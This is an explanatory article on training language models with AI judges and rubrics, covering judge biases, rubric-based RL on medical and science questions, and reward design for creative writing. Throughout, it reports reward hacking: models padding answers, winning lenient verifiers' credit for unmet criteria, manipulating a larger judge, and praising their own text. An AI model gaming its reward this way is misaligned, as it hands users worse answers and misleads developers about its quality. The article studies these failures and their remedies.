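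The order of the answers had almost no effect in Soumik's test, with scores of 0.04 or less. But the test used pairs of identical answers, which are easy to call a tie, so it doesn't support his general conclusion that this bias, prominent in earlier research, is now negligible. When Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) swapped the order of different answers in *Will the Judge Flip?*, four small open judges changed their choice in 32% to 50% of the pairs from one difficult benchmark and in 17% to 38% from another. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two small commercial models. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, but GPT-4.1-mini did so on only 17, which could easily be chance.

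Order bias is the least dangerous of these biases in RL, because a chatbot can't affect whether its answer comes first. It can change the length and formatting of its answers, so if the judge gives higher scores to answers with headings, training will produce more headings.

Researchers disagree about whether judges favour their own answers. A judge that votes for its own inferior answer may simply be unable to tell which answer is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two explanations by replacing the judge's answer with an equally inferior one from another model. On one benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 39.1% of being the better one, and gave other models' inferior answers about 32%. Only the difference of 6.8 percentage points counts as a preference for itself. Across all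 their tests, this comparison accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that judges' preference for their own answers disappeared when they didn't know who had produced an answer. Labelling an answer as the judge's own raised its score, even when the label was false. On medical questions, however, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and that hiding the author's identity removed only about 8% of the effect.

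These results may be compatible. A judge model that has learned something false about a drug will probably repeat it in an answer and then rate that answer highly, without recognising the answer as its own. It would rate another model's answer with the same mistake just as highly. Whether this counts as self-preference matters little for RL, because a chatbot trained on the judge's scores will learn the mistake either way.

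### The case for model judges

People are biased and inconsistent too, and they cost far more than model judges. In Soumik's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about a tenth of a cent per comparison, even when it judged each pair in both orders, so a million comparisons would cost about $1,000. A person who spent one minute on each would need more than eight years of full-time work. Reasoning judges need more computing, and Liu and colleagues used as many chips to run theirs as to train the chatbot, but that is still much cheaper than employing people on such a scale.

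Judges also improve with better methods and better models. Soumik had them assess each answer against a list of criteria, write out their reasoning and repeat the comparison with the answers in reverse order. This raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human verdicts by 7.5 percentage points, to 71.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4's by 11.5 points, to 69.5%. The judges in all these experiments are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may resist the tricks that fooled gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. But the chatbots being trained are improving too, and in Liu and colleagues' experiment an 8B model learned to fool a judge many times its size.

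Perhaps the most promising reply is that developers can retrain the judge when a chatbot learns to exploit it. Bharadwaj and colleagues did something similar for known biases in reward models by adding training pairs in which the version with exaggerated length, flattery or another feature was marked as worse. Conflicts with the human majority fell modestly, from 39.4% to 32.5%. Liu and colleagues recommend updating judges throughout training and combining several judges, but they tested neither idea.

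Retraining needs a reliable source of new labels. DeepSeek could update its judge of proofs because experts or other models could confirm that a reported error was real. Mistakes in a chatbot's answers are seldom so easy to confirm. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, new labels from the gold judge would have made the problem worse, because that judge would have rated the manipulative answers as excellent. The researchers spotted the manipulation by reading a small sample. Although people can't score a million answers, they can read a hundred at regular intervals and label any new trick before training reinforces it much further.

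## Medical and scientific answers scored against a rubric

A rubric lists weighted criteria for one particular question, written in advance, so the judge only has to decide whether an answer meets each of them. A judge that gives one overall mark also has to work out what makes an answer good. In experiments on medical and scientific questions, small models have learned more from rubrics than from overall marks. But a lenient judge may credit criteria that an answer doesn't meet. Even a careful judge can give high scores to long answers with many errors, because most rubrics list what to include but little of what to leave out.

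### Many small verdicts

Rubrics come from education, where they make marking more consistent. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) describe a fine-grained kind in which every criterion is a yes-or-no question. "Does the response tell the user to see a doctor?" is much easier to answer consistently than "Is this good medical advice?"

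Most of the medical research relies on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, about 48,000 criteria in all, or nearly ten per conversation. An answer gains points for meeting some criteria, such as advising the user to see a health professional, and loses points for others, such as listing a hormonal contraceptive as non-hormonal. A language model then checks each answer against the criteria, so the physicians work on each conversation only once, however many answers the model marks. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give HealthBench's scoring rule:

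score = points for all criteria met ÷ total of the positive points

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a rubric for a question about a 50-year-old man whose blood is dangerously acidic. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give him in the first four hours. A formula based on his weight and blood results gives a total of 780 milliequivalents (mEq), the unit for such doses. The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause harm. The table shows five of the rubric's seven criteria and the points that two invented answers would earn. Answer A calculates the 780 mEq correctly and recommends all of it without a warning. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but shows no calculation.

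| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the formula to find the full requirement | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Explains why the first dose is only part of the total | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Recommends the full amount without mentioning the risk | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Total | | 7 | 9 |

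The positive weights add up to 17, so HealthBench's rule gives A a score of 7 ÷ 17, or 0.41, and B a score of 9 ÷ 17, or 0.53. B scores only slightly higher, even though A recommends more than five times the right dose. Under the instructions for writing these rubrics, an answer that misses an essential criterion is invalid. But in a weighted sum, it only loses some points, which it can earn back on other criteria. A gate like TripScore's would be safer for a dose, because an answer that fails it can't make up for the failure elsewhere.

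In training, Gunjal and colleagues used a slightly different rule. They reworded negative criteria as positive ones, such as "avoids misinformation", and gave them a weight of 0.9. Essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Under this rule, A would score 0.40 and B 0.60 on the same five criteria.

### Rubrics written by a model

Experts have written few rubrics, so Gunjal and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, had language models write them. GPT-4o wrote rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions, and o3-mini did the same for about 20,000 scientific ones. Each model received a question and a reference answer, and labelled each criterion it wrote as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake). Each criterion had to make sense on its own, so a judge could apply it without expert knowledge.

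Some reference answers contain very little of the expertise they are supposed to supply. For one chemistry question, the reference answer is a single sentence saying that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. The rubric has seven criteria, so most of them must have come from the question or from the model's own knowledge. The question also asks about "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers", and one criterion, weighted 4, rewards explaining how immulcifiers affect solubility. A model that pointed out the mistake might lose those points. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defects in rubrics before RL begins, and argues that other remedies leave the defects in place.

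Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In the explicit method, the judge decides separately whether the answer meets each criterion, and a program divides the weight of the criteria met by the total weight. In the implicit method, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single mark from 1 to 10. The explicit method makes it easy to see why an answer scored badly, but the implicit method did better overall, perhaps because the judge can count a dangerous dose more heavily than its weight in the rubric would.

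RLVR is a special case of the explicit method. If a rubric has a single criterion with a weight of 1, such as that the final answer is 77, the reward is 1 or 0, as in RLVR. This mathematical equivalence doesn't make other rubrics as reliable as an answer key, because a language model has to check their criteria.

### How much the rubrics helped

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 16 attempts per question and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Compared with rewards from a judge that gave one overall mark without a rubric, the implicit method raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. These gains are relative, so a 31% gain would take a score of 25% to about 33%.

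The smaller gain, on GPQA-Diamond, is better evidence than the 31% gain on HealthBench. GPQA-Diamond has known answers, and a program could mark most of the responses. GPT-4o-mini marked the HealthBench answers and also provided the rewards in training, so some of the 31% may come from the trained model learning what GPT-4o-mini tends to accept.

Another experiment trained the model on some of HealthBench's own conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. The experiment helps separate the effect of the rubric from the effect of the expert knowledge behind it.

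| What the judge received in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the question and the attempt | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone or a rubric alone raised the score by about 8 percentage points, and a rubric written from a reference answer raised it by 12. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method significantly beat a judge with a reference answer, but a difference of 0.3 points on 1,000 conversations doesn't support that. The evidence is stronger for rubrics written from reference answers, which beat the same judge by 4.2 points.

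Rubrics written for each question also worked better than four generic criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information, applied to every question. The details of the weighting hardly mattered. The model scored 37.2% with or without the pitfalls, and 38.8% when the judge wasn't given the importance labels. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that pitfalls made no difference because it is hard for a model to predict which mistakes an answer will contain.

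### When the judge gives credit too easily

Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI and including several of the same researchers, studied the effects of training a model on rubric scores for longer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Gunjal and colleagues had also used GPT-4o-mini as their judge. Mahmoud and colleagues then had three newer models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, check the same answers against the same rubrics.

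Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit, and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credit that all three judges reject ÷ weight of all new credit

If the model gained credit for criteria worth 20 points, and all three judges said the answers didn't meet criteria worth 8 of those points, the rate would be 40%.

| | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
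|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the three judges before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the three judges before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% throughout |
| Exploitation rate, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% throughout |

Before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel on five out of six medical criteria, but by the end most of the new credit it gave was undeserved. Larger models of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the medical model trained with the weak verifier improved from 21.4% to 29.3% in 200 steps and then fell to 27.7%. With the strong verifier, it reached 31.9% by step 350 and stayed close to that.

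Mahmoud and colleagues compared the three judges and both verifiers with medical and scientific experts on about 3,200 criteria in each field, scoring perfect agreement as 100. On medical criteria, the judges scored between 79.7 and 80.9 and the strong verifier scored 80.2. By this measure the strong verifier was as accurate as the panel, so some of the credit that the panel rejected may have been deserved. The weak verifier scored 76.3, about four points lower, which suggests that a small difference in accuracy can have a large effect once a model trains on the verdicts.

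The verifiers made three kinds of mistake, in nearly equal shares. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, such as naming a dose without the period over which to give it. They credited points that an answer implied but never stated. They also accepted statements that were only related to what the criterion required or on the same topic. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions. Its instructions already said to give credit only if an answer met every part of a criterion, so a clearer instruction may not help much, but splitting each compound criterion into several simple ones might.

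Stronger judges used to detect hacking may also be fooled, as the gold judge was in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting biases in a judge. Because they know what the biases are, they can see when a model begins to exploit one. They study how easily a model discovers each bias and how much it gains from exploiting it.

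### When the rubric leaves out what matters

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a problem that a perfectly accurate verifier wouldn't solve. They had the three judges compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong verifier against those from the untrained model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

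The judges without a rubric also marked each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

During training, the average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics encouraged this. They sorted almost 13,000 criteria by type and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a kind of formatting. Only 8.6% went to avoiding errors or other unwanted content.

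Suppose an extra sentence has a 10% chance of meeting some criterion and a 20% chance of being false. If no criterion covers false statements, adding the sentence raises the expected reward, and so does adding ten more like it. Some rubrics do have a criterion for containing no medical errors, but a yes-or-no criterion deters errors only weakly, because only the first error lowers the score.

The evidence for this explanation is only a correlation. Answers that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to be longer and to contain more claims, including more wrong ones, but nobody trained a model on more balanced rubrics to see whether the problem went away. The judges' instructions also made the result more likely, because judges had to pay special attention to false claims and mark a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That is a sensible standard for medical advice,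 but judges without such instructions might have rated the trained model higher.

The overall mark also fell much less on HealthBench's conversations, by 0.24 instead of 1.02. Mahmoud and colleagues note that HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 22.5% of the weight on things to avoid. But that can't explain the smaller decline, because the model had trained on other rubrics and the judges who gave these marks didn't see any. The result suggests that the harm depends on the kind of question as well as the rubric.

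### Stopping in time, or changing the rubric

If quality rises and then falls, a developer could stop training at the peak. But the training reward doesn't show where the peak is, because it keeps rising, and having a panel of three of the best models check every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured the probability the model assigned to each answer with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks as the model learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked.

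In the same test, before any training, the model earned about 75% of the available reward on medical questions when it could see the rubric, and about 25% when it couldn't. Training with the weak verifier never raised its score without the rubric above 38%. Some criteria state a fact that the answer should contain, so seeing them partly gives away the answer. But the model could do much of what it had seemed unable to do once it was told what the markers were looking for.

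A developer can also make the rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random selection of the criteria at each training step, usually 30% or 50%. The remaining criteria are the same for every attempt at a question, so GRPO can still compare the attempts fairly. The method changes one line of the reward program and needs no extra judging.

Randomly dropping criteria might help because it gives a steadier signal to an answer that is better in several ways than to one that relies on a single trick, such as opening with a neat summary to satisfy a criterion about organisation. Suppose an answer is 4 points ahead of its group, and each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped. If the whole lead comes from one criterion worth 4 points, the lead is 4 half the time and 0 otherwise, so it averages 2 with a standard deviation of 2. If the lead comes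 from four criteria worth 1 point each, it still averages 2, but the standard deviation is only 1. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition and haven't shown that it is why the method works.

They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger and much more expensive judge, to check the results on separate medical and scientific benchmarks. These are the stronger judge's scores for the 8B model:

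| | Best score during training | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine, about half dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, about half dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but barely raised the peak. A developer who used the full rubric and stopped at the best point would have had a better model than one who used dropout and kept training. Still, dropout adds almost no overhead and gives some protection if a developer misjudges when to stop. Each setting had only one run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

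Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which make dropout less effective. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a whole. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the attempts did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, with an average of 27.0% in medicine. Yang and colleagues suggest that this weighting puts the most pressure on the criteria the model is learning to exploit.

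Dropout can't add a criterion that is missing from the rubric, so someone has to revise the rubric as training reveals new failures. *DR Tulu* (2025) uses rubrics that evolve during training for a research assistant that searches the web and must support every non-trivial claim with evidence it has found. Mahmoud and colleagues cite it to support the argument that rubrics written in advance miss failures that appear only as the model changes. When the rubric changes, a higher score may mean that the answers have improved or that the criteria have become easier, so developers need a separate, fixed test to measure progress.

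### A critic that looks for one error

Another approach avoids listing every criterion. If an answer's worst claim is correct, the whole answer is free of errors, so a critic that could always find the worst claim would need to check only that one. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to find that claim, alongside the model that writes the answers.

In the main experiment, a model writes a short biography and the critic flags one claim as wrong. An outside program checks the claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is wrong, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the writer gets 0. If it is right, the rewards are reversed. As the writer stops making one kind of mistake, the critic has to find others.

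On eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-8B, the method raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9% using about 77,000 checks. Checking every fact took about 439,000 checks and reached 86.7%, while training against a conventional reward model reached only 72.3%. The test covered only 50 people, so the two-point lead over checking every fact is less impressive than the reduction in checks.

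Both the outside check and the critic's training mattered. When Wu and colleagues replaced the check results with random ones, a smaller model ended up slightly less accurate than before training. When they kept the critic fixed, the model's accuracy was 82.5%, about the same as the 81.7% with a trained critic, but its biographies contained 17.8 correct facts on average instead of 21.6. It had learned to avoid errors partly by saying less. The medical rubrics had the opposite effect, since rewarding a model for including things encourages padding. Rewarding it for avoiding errors encourages short, cautious answers, so a developer probably needs both kinds of reward.

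The critic can raise an error that nobody listed in advance, which a fixed rubric can't do, but there still has to be a way to check whether the error is real. Wikipedia can confirm a date of birth, and running a program can show whether it handles an empty input, the kind of failure that the critic looks for in Wu and colleagues' other experiment. Neither method could determine whether an answer to a frightened patient was too reassuring.

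### Who chooses the criteria

Physicians decided what counts as a good answer in HealthBench. Rubrics written by a model gave a slightly higher score than the physicians' rubrics, but the model worked from reference answers that experts had written, and its rubrics were less useful without them. The test also used the physicians' criteria in both cases, so the higher score doesn't mean that a model can take over deciding what counts as a good answer.

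Two physicians may disagree about whether an answer meets a fixed criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues say that their judges scored around 80 out of 100 for agreement with experts, which is within the range that earlier studies found for agreement between experts.

Some questions also depend on what the patient wants. Suppose someone with advanced cancer asks whether to have another round of chemotherapy. A rubric can reward an answer for giving the likely benefit in months and describing the side effects, but it can't determine whether those months are worth the time in hospital to this patient. The best criterion might be whether the answer includes a question about the patient's priorities, but a physician would have to think of adding that criterion to the rubric.

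Order and emphasis are also hard to itemise. An answer to someone with chest pain could contain every fact on the list but mention calling an ambulance only in the ninth paragraph. A physician who saw this could add a criterion that urgent advice must come first, but each new criterion covers one failure that somebody noticed, and a model in training can find others. Gunjal and colleagues' implicit method partly avoids this, since a judge that reads the rubric and gives a single mark can also consider how the answer reads as a whole. But this brings back the overall verdict that the rubric was meant to replace, along with the judge's own bias toward length and formatting.

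## Creative writing, where many different answers are good

Ten good writers will write ten different short stories about a lighthouse, and several may be excellent. A language model can also write many different stories, but RL favours whatever scores highest. If a judge slightly prefers one kind of story, enough training can leave the model writing almost nothing else. Each story may still be good, so a reader would notice the loss of variety only after reading several. Most rewards don't measure variety, because they score the quality of each story separately.

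### How a slight preference takes over

Many developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, give the usual objective, which is to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × KL divergence

Here the KL divergence measures the drift, and β sets its price. A standard derivation gives the probabilities that do best on this objective:

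new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be divided by their total to make them add up to 1.

Suppose a model writes one of two stories about the lighthouse, the first 80% of the time and the second 20%, and the judge scores the second 0.1 higher. Only the difference in score matters, so the first story can have a factor of 1. If β is 0.05, the second has a factor of e^(0.1 ÷ 0.05) = e², or about 7.39. That gives 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the first story and 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48 for the second, whose new probability is 1.48 ÷ 2.28, or about 65%. Smaller values of β have a much stronger effect:

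| β | Probability of the second story |
|---|---|
| Before training | 20% |
| 0.1 | 40% |
| 0.05 | 65% |
| 0.02 | 97% |
| 0.01 | 99.98% |

At β = 0.01, the first story appears about once in 5,500 attempts. It may be nearly as good as the second, or better if the 0.1 difference in reward came from the judge's bias toward sad endings. The same effect is desirable in mathematics, where it makes wrong answers rare.

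If the two stories had equal scores, the best policy would keep the 80:20 split. So the formula preserves variety among answers that the judge considers equally good. But judges rarely give exactly equal scores, and a low β turns a small difference in score into a large difference in probability. If one of a hundred equally likely stories scores 0.1 higher than the rest, a β of 0.02 raises its probability from 1% to 60%.

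The formula describes where training would end up if it ran for long enough, but real runs usually stop earlier. Some developers leave out the penalty, which makes β zero, so the best policy always writes the top-scoring story. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) leaves it out because recent research had found that it made little difference to reasoning tasks. Raising β preserves variety, but it also preserves the starting model's faults, because the penalty applies to every change, good or bad.

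### Rubrics for tone and style

In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built a collection of more than 10,000 rubrics, each written by people, language models or both together. As with the medical rubrics, a judge scores each criterion and a program combines the scores.

One of the rubrics, for a style called Plain Narrative, gives up to five points each for voice, ideas and language. It favours short sentences, concrete details and restrained emotion, and it penalises clichés, preaching and anything that sounds like a chatbot. This is fairly precise for something as vague as tone, but even a good farce or ornate fairy tale would score badly. A developer who used this rubric for every request would therefore get one kind of story.

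The style also leaves room for interpretation. In one of the paper's examples, the trained model is asked when it felt most alive and tells a story about a mountain. It writes that the alpine wind "ceased its whisper", which is hardly plain language. The model also invented the memory, but the rubric rewards a voice that seems authentic.

Huang and colleagues used a more complex scoring rule than a weighted sum. Failing an essential criterion can cancel all the other points, and extra points on one criterion count for less once an answer does well enough on it. Early in training, the model still learned to exploit particular criteria. The researchers examined answers with suspiciously high rewards, sorted the exploits into types and wrote another rubric to penalise them, which let later training run for longer.

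They trained on about 5,000 requests, chosen from more than 900,000. They dropped requests on which the starting model scored very high, because it had little left to learn from them, and those on which it scored very low, because many were of poor quality. Training on strict instructions and creative tasks at the same time often made the model worse overall, so they trained it on strict instructions first and creative tasks afterwards.

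The starting model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, improved from 77.8 to 81.9 on a creative-writing benchmark and from 75.7 to 80.1 on WritingBench, a broader writing test. DeepSeek-V3, a model more than twenty times the size, scored 80.1 and 74.1 on the same tests. Across the seven main tests, the average gain was 5.2 points, or 3.9 excluding Judgemark, which tests how well a model judges writing and had the biggest gain, 13 points. Models grade both writing tests, and another experiment gives good reason for caution about WritingBench.

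### Choosing between two stories

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used comparisons between pairs of texts to train Qwen3-32B-Base, a model that had learned only to predict text. Most of the writing requests were in Chinese.

The researchers first trained a judge model on about 10,000 pairs of texts with known human preferences. The judge writes down what matters for the particular request, criticises both texts and gives each a score from 0 to 10. For each request, the model being trained writes a group of attempts, such as 16. Comparing every pair would take 120 comparisons, so the method picks one attempt at random as a temporary reference and compares the others with it. An attempt that beats the reference gets +1 and one that doesn't gets −1. If the reference is so good or bad that at least 13 of the 16 results are the same, training skips the group.

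The reference improves along with the model, so the standard keeps rising. But the method does nothing to protect variety. A story that the judge finds barely better than the reference earns the same +1 as one it finds far better, so a slight but consistent preference is rewarded as much as a strong one.

For comparison, Jia and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO and a conventional reward model that gives each text a single score. The resulting model's answers deteriorated into largely unreadable gibberish, yet it scored 8.87 on WritingBench, higher than every other model in the comparison, including DeepSeek-R1. The model trained on pairs scored 8.29. On the team's own test, where a separate reward model that agreed closely with people marked the answers, the model trained on pairs scored 3.84 and the other scored 2.83.

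The model trained with the conventional reward model also learned to praise its own writing. Explanations of how well the text met the request made up about 22% of its average answer, compared with 4% for the model trained on pairs.

Oddly, training worked better with the less accurate judge. On a test of cultural and creative writing, the pairwise judge picked the text that people preferred 57.5% of the time, only a little better than guessing, while the conventional reward model did so 64.7% of the time. This fits the chatbot experiments, where a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted how useful it was in training. But the two runs differed in the use of pairs, the judge's written reasoning and the training algorithm, so the experiment doesn't show which of these helped.

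### What human readers preferred

Jia and colleagues also asked people to compare the models' writing. For this they used a second model, Writing-R1, which had learned from examples of good answers before RL began. The readers compared its texts with those of two other models on 166 requests:

| Writing-R1 compared with | Better | About the same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before RL | 47 | 106 | 13 |
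| The same model trained with single scores | 28 | 120 | 18 |

The first row is good evidence that RL on pairs improved the writing, although readers saw no clear difference in nearly two thirds of cases. The second row is much weaker evidence, because a split at least as uneven as 28 to 18 would come up nearly one time in five if the readers who had a preference had chosen by tossing a coin. The writer trained with the conventional reward model did almost as well as Writing-R1. Starting from a model that could already write seems to have kept it from collapsing into gibberish.

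The readers saw only one text from each model for each request, so this test couldn't show whether Writing-R1 wrote much the same story every time.

### Criteria written for each pair

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, combined rubrics with comparisons. A general-purpose model first lists the main differences between two answers and then writes weighted criteria about those differences. On each criterion, it gives a verdict from −2 (the first answer is clearly worse) to +2 (clearly better), and a program computes

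score = sum of (weight × verdict) ÷ sum of weights

Suppose one story has a much better ending than another (+2) but slightly worse dialogue (−1). If the ending has a weight of 3 and the dialogue a weight of 2, the first story's score is (3 × 2 + 2 × −1) ÷ 5, or 0.8. The reward can also include points for requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit.

This method suits fiction because nobody has to describe the ideal story in advance. The judge can compare two ghost stories on suspense and two comic stories on their jokes. It needs no special training because it creates its criteria from written principles that people can read and edit. But those principles are still a fixed standard, and a model can learn which kind of story they favour.

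The best version of the judge agreed with the recorded preferences in an average of 89.4% of cases across four benchmarks, compared with 86.1% when it scored each answer separately. The researchers then trained the same starting model on the same requests with each kind of reward. The average score over five tests was 68.4 with a conventional reward model, 69.4 with separate scores and 71.3 with comparisons. Judgemark again accounted for most of the gain, rising from 43.8 to 54.4, while the score on a test of emotional intelligence fell by a point. None of the five tests directly measured creative writing, so the case for using this method to train models to write stories rests mainly on how well its judge predicts preferences.

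### Rewarding closeness to a reference

Jiang and colleagues avoid judging quality during training by comparing each attempt with a good answer written in advance. Their method is called RLVRR, for reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards. GPT-4o-mini writes the reference answers, lists the points each one makes and picks out keywords for each point, about 15% of the words in all. During training, a program looks for those keywords in the attempt and computes a content score for each point:

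content score = longest run of keywords in the same order ÷ number of keywords in the longer list

Matching keywords must be in the same order as in the reference, but they don't have to be adjacent. If the reference has the keywords *lighthouse, storm, letter, daughter* and an attempt has *storm, lighthouse, daughter*, the longest match is two words, such as *storm, daughter*, and the score is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. The content scores are averaged over all the points. The reward is the mean of that average and a style score, which comes from short programs that check features such as length and formatting.

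The order and the division both matter. When the researchers rewarded only the share of keywords that appeared, the model wrote extremely long answers to fit more of them in. With the full method, a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, achieved these averages over five tests of open-ended answers:

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6 |
| Imitating 10,000 reference answers | 26.7 |
| Imitating 100,000 reference answers | 30.5 |
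| RL with a reward model | 28.8 |
| RL with RLVRR | 31.1 |

The RL runs used 10,000 requests, a tenth of the data used for imitation, and RLVRR still did slightly better. It took less than 1% more computing time than a run with random rewards. These results make sense for ordinary chatbot requests, where two good explanations of inflation, for example, will share many keywords.

Two good stories may have hardly any content in common. A story about a baker's feud would get no credit for content if the reference was about a storm and a letter, even if the baker story was better. Jiang and colleagues use three references and count the best match for each point, but GPT-4o-mini wrote all three, and using only one lowered the average by just 0.4.

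They also tested whether the method reduces variety, using Self-BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a model's answers to the same request share. RLVRR scored 24.0, compared with 23.9 for the reward model and 23.7 for a standard chatbot version of Qwen, so by this measure it barely reduced variety. But Self-BLEU compares only wording, so five versions of one plot would score as varied if they were worded differently.

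### Doing without a judge

Zhou and colleagues also use a reference answer, but their method, VeriFree, has neither a judge nor a keyword program. The model writes only its reasoning. Training then adds the reference answer to the end and measures how probable the model finds it:

reward = probability of the reference answer, given the question and the reasoning

Suppose the question is the sum of the primes below 20, and after some reasoning the model would answer 77 with a probability of 0.6. In ordinary RLVR, the model would write an answer and get a reward of 1 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest. VeriFree gives a reward of 0.6 every time. The average is the same, but the reward no longer depends on which final answer the model happens to pick, so the signal is steadier. VeriFree also trains the model to make the reference answer more likely, with more weight when the reasoning already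 leads to it.

This equivalence holds only if exactly one string is correct. If the reference is 8/5 and the model writes 8/5 half the time and 1.6 the other half, it is always right but gets a reward of 0.5. This matters little for short answers with one meaning, because good reasoning still makes the reference more likely than bad reasoning does. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in subjects from law to physics, VeriFree raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33.3% to 46.9%, compared with 47.0% for training with a specialised model as the verifier.

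Many different stories can be good answers to the same prompt, but the reward is based on the probability the model gives to one reference story. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its words, so even if the model gave each word of a 500-word reference a probability of one half, the reward would be about 10⁻¹⁵¹. Averaging over the words would produce a more usable number but still favour reasoning that leads to that particular story. If the reference was a tragedy and the model planned an excellent comedy, the plan would make the reference less likely and lower the reward. Itineraries have the same problem. If the reference for Lisbon is full of museums, careful reasoning towards a week of beaches gets a lower reward than a vague thought about museums.

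Jiang and colleagues point out that researchers had tested VeriFree and a similar method, RLPR, only on answers of about ten words. When Jiang's team used RLPR on longer answers, the 3B model averaged 27.5, which was below the 31.1 it reached with RLVRR but slightly above its average after imitating the same number of references. So rewarding the probability of a long reference can teach a model something, but apparently little that it wouldn't learn by imitating the reference.

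### How alike different models are

A reader bored with one chatbot's stories could try another, if the two write differently. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were on a scale where 1 means identical.

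For 79% of model-request pairs, the model's answers to the request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

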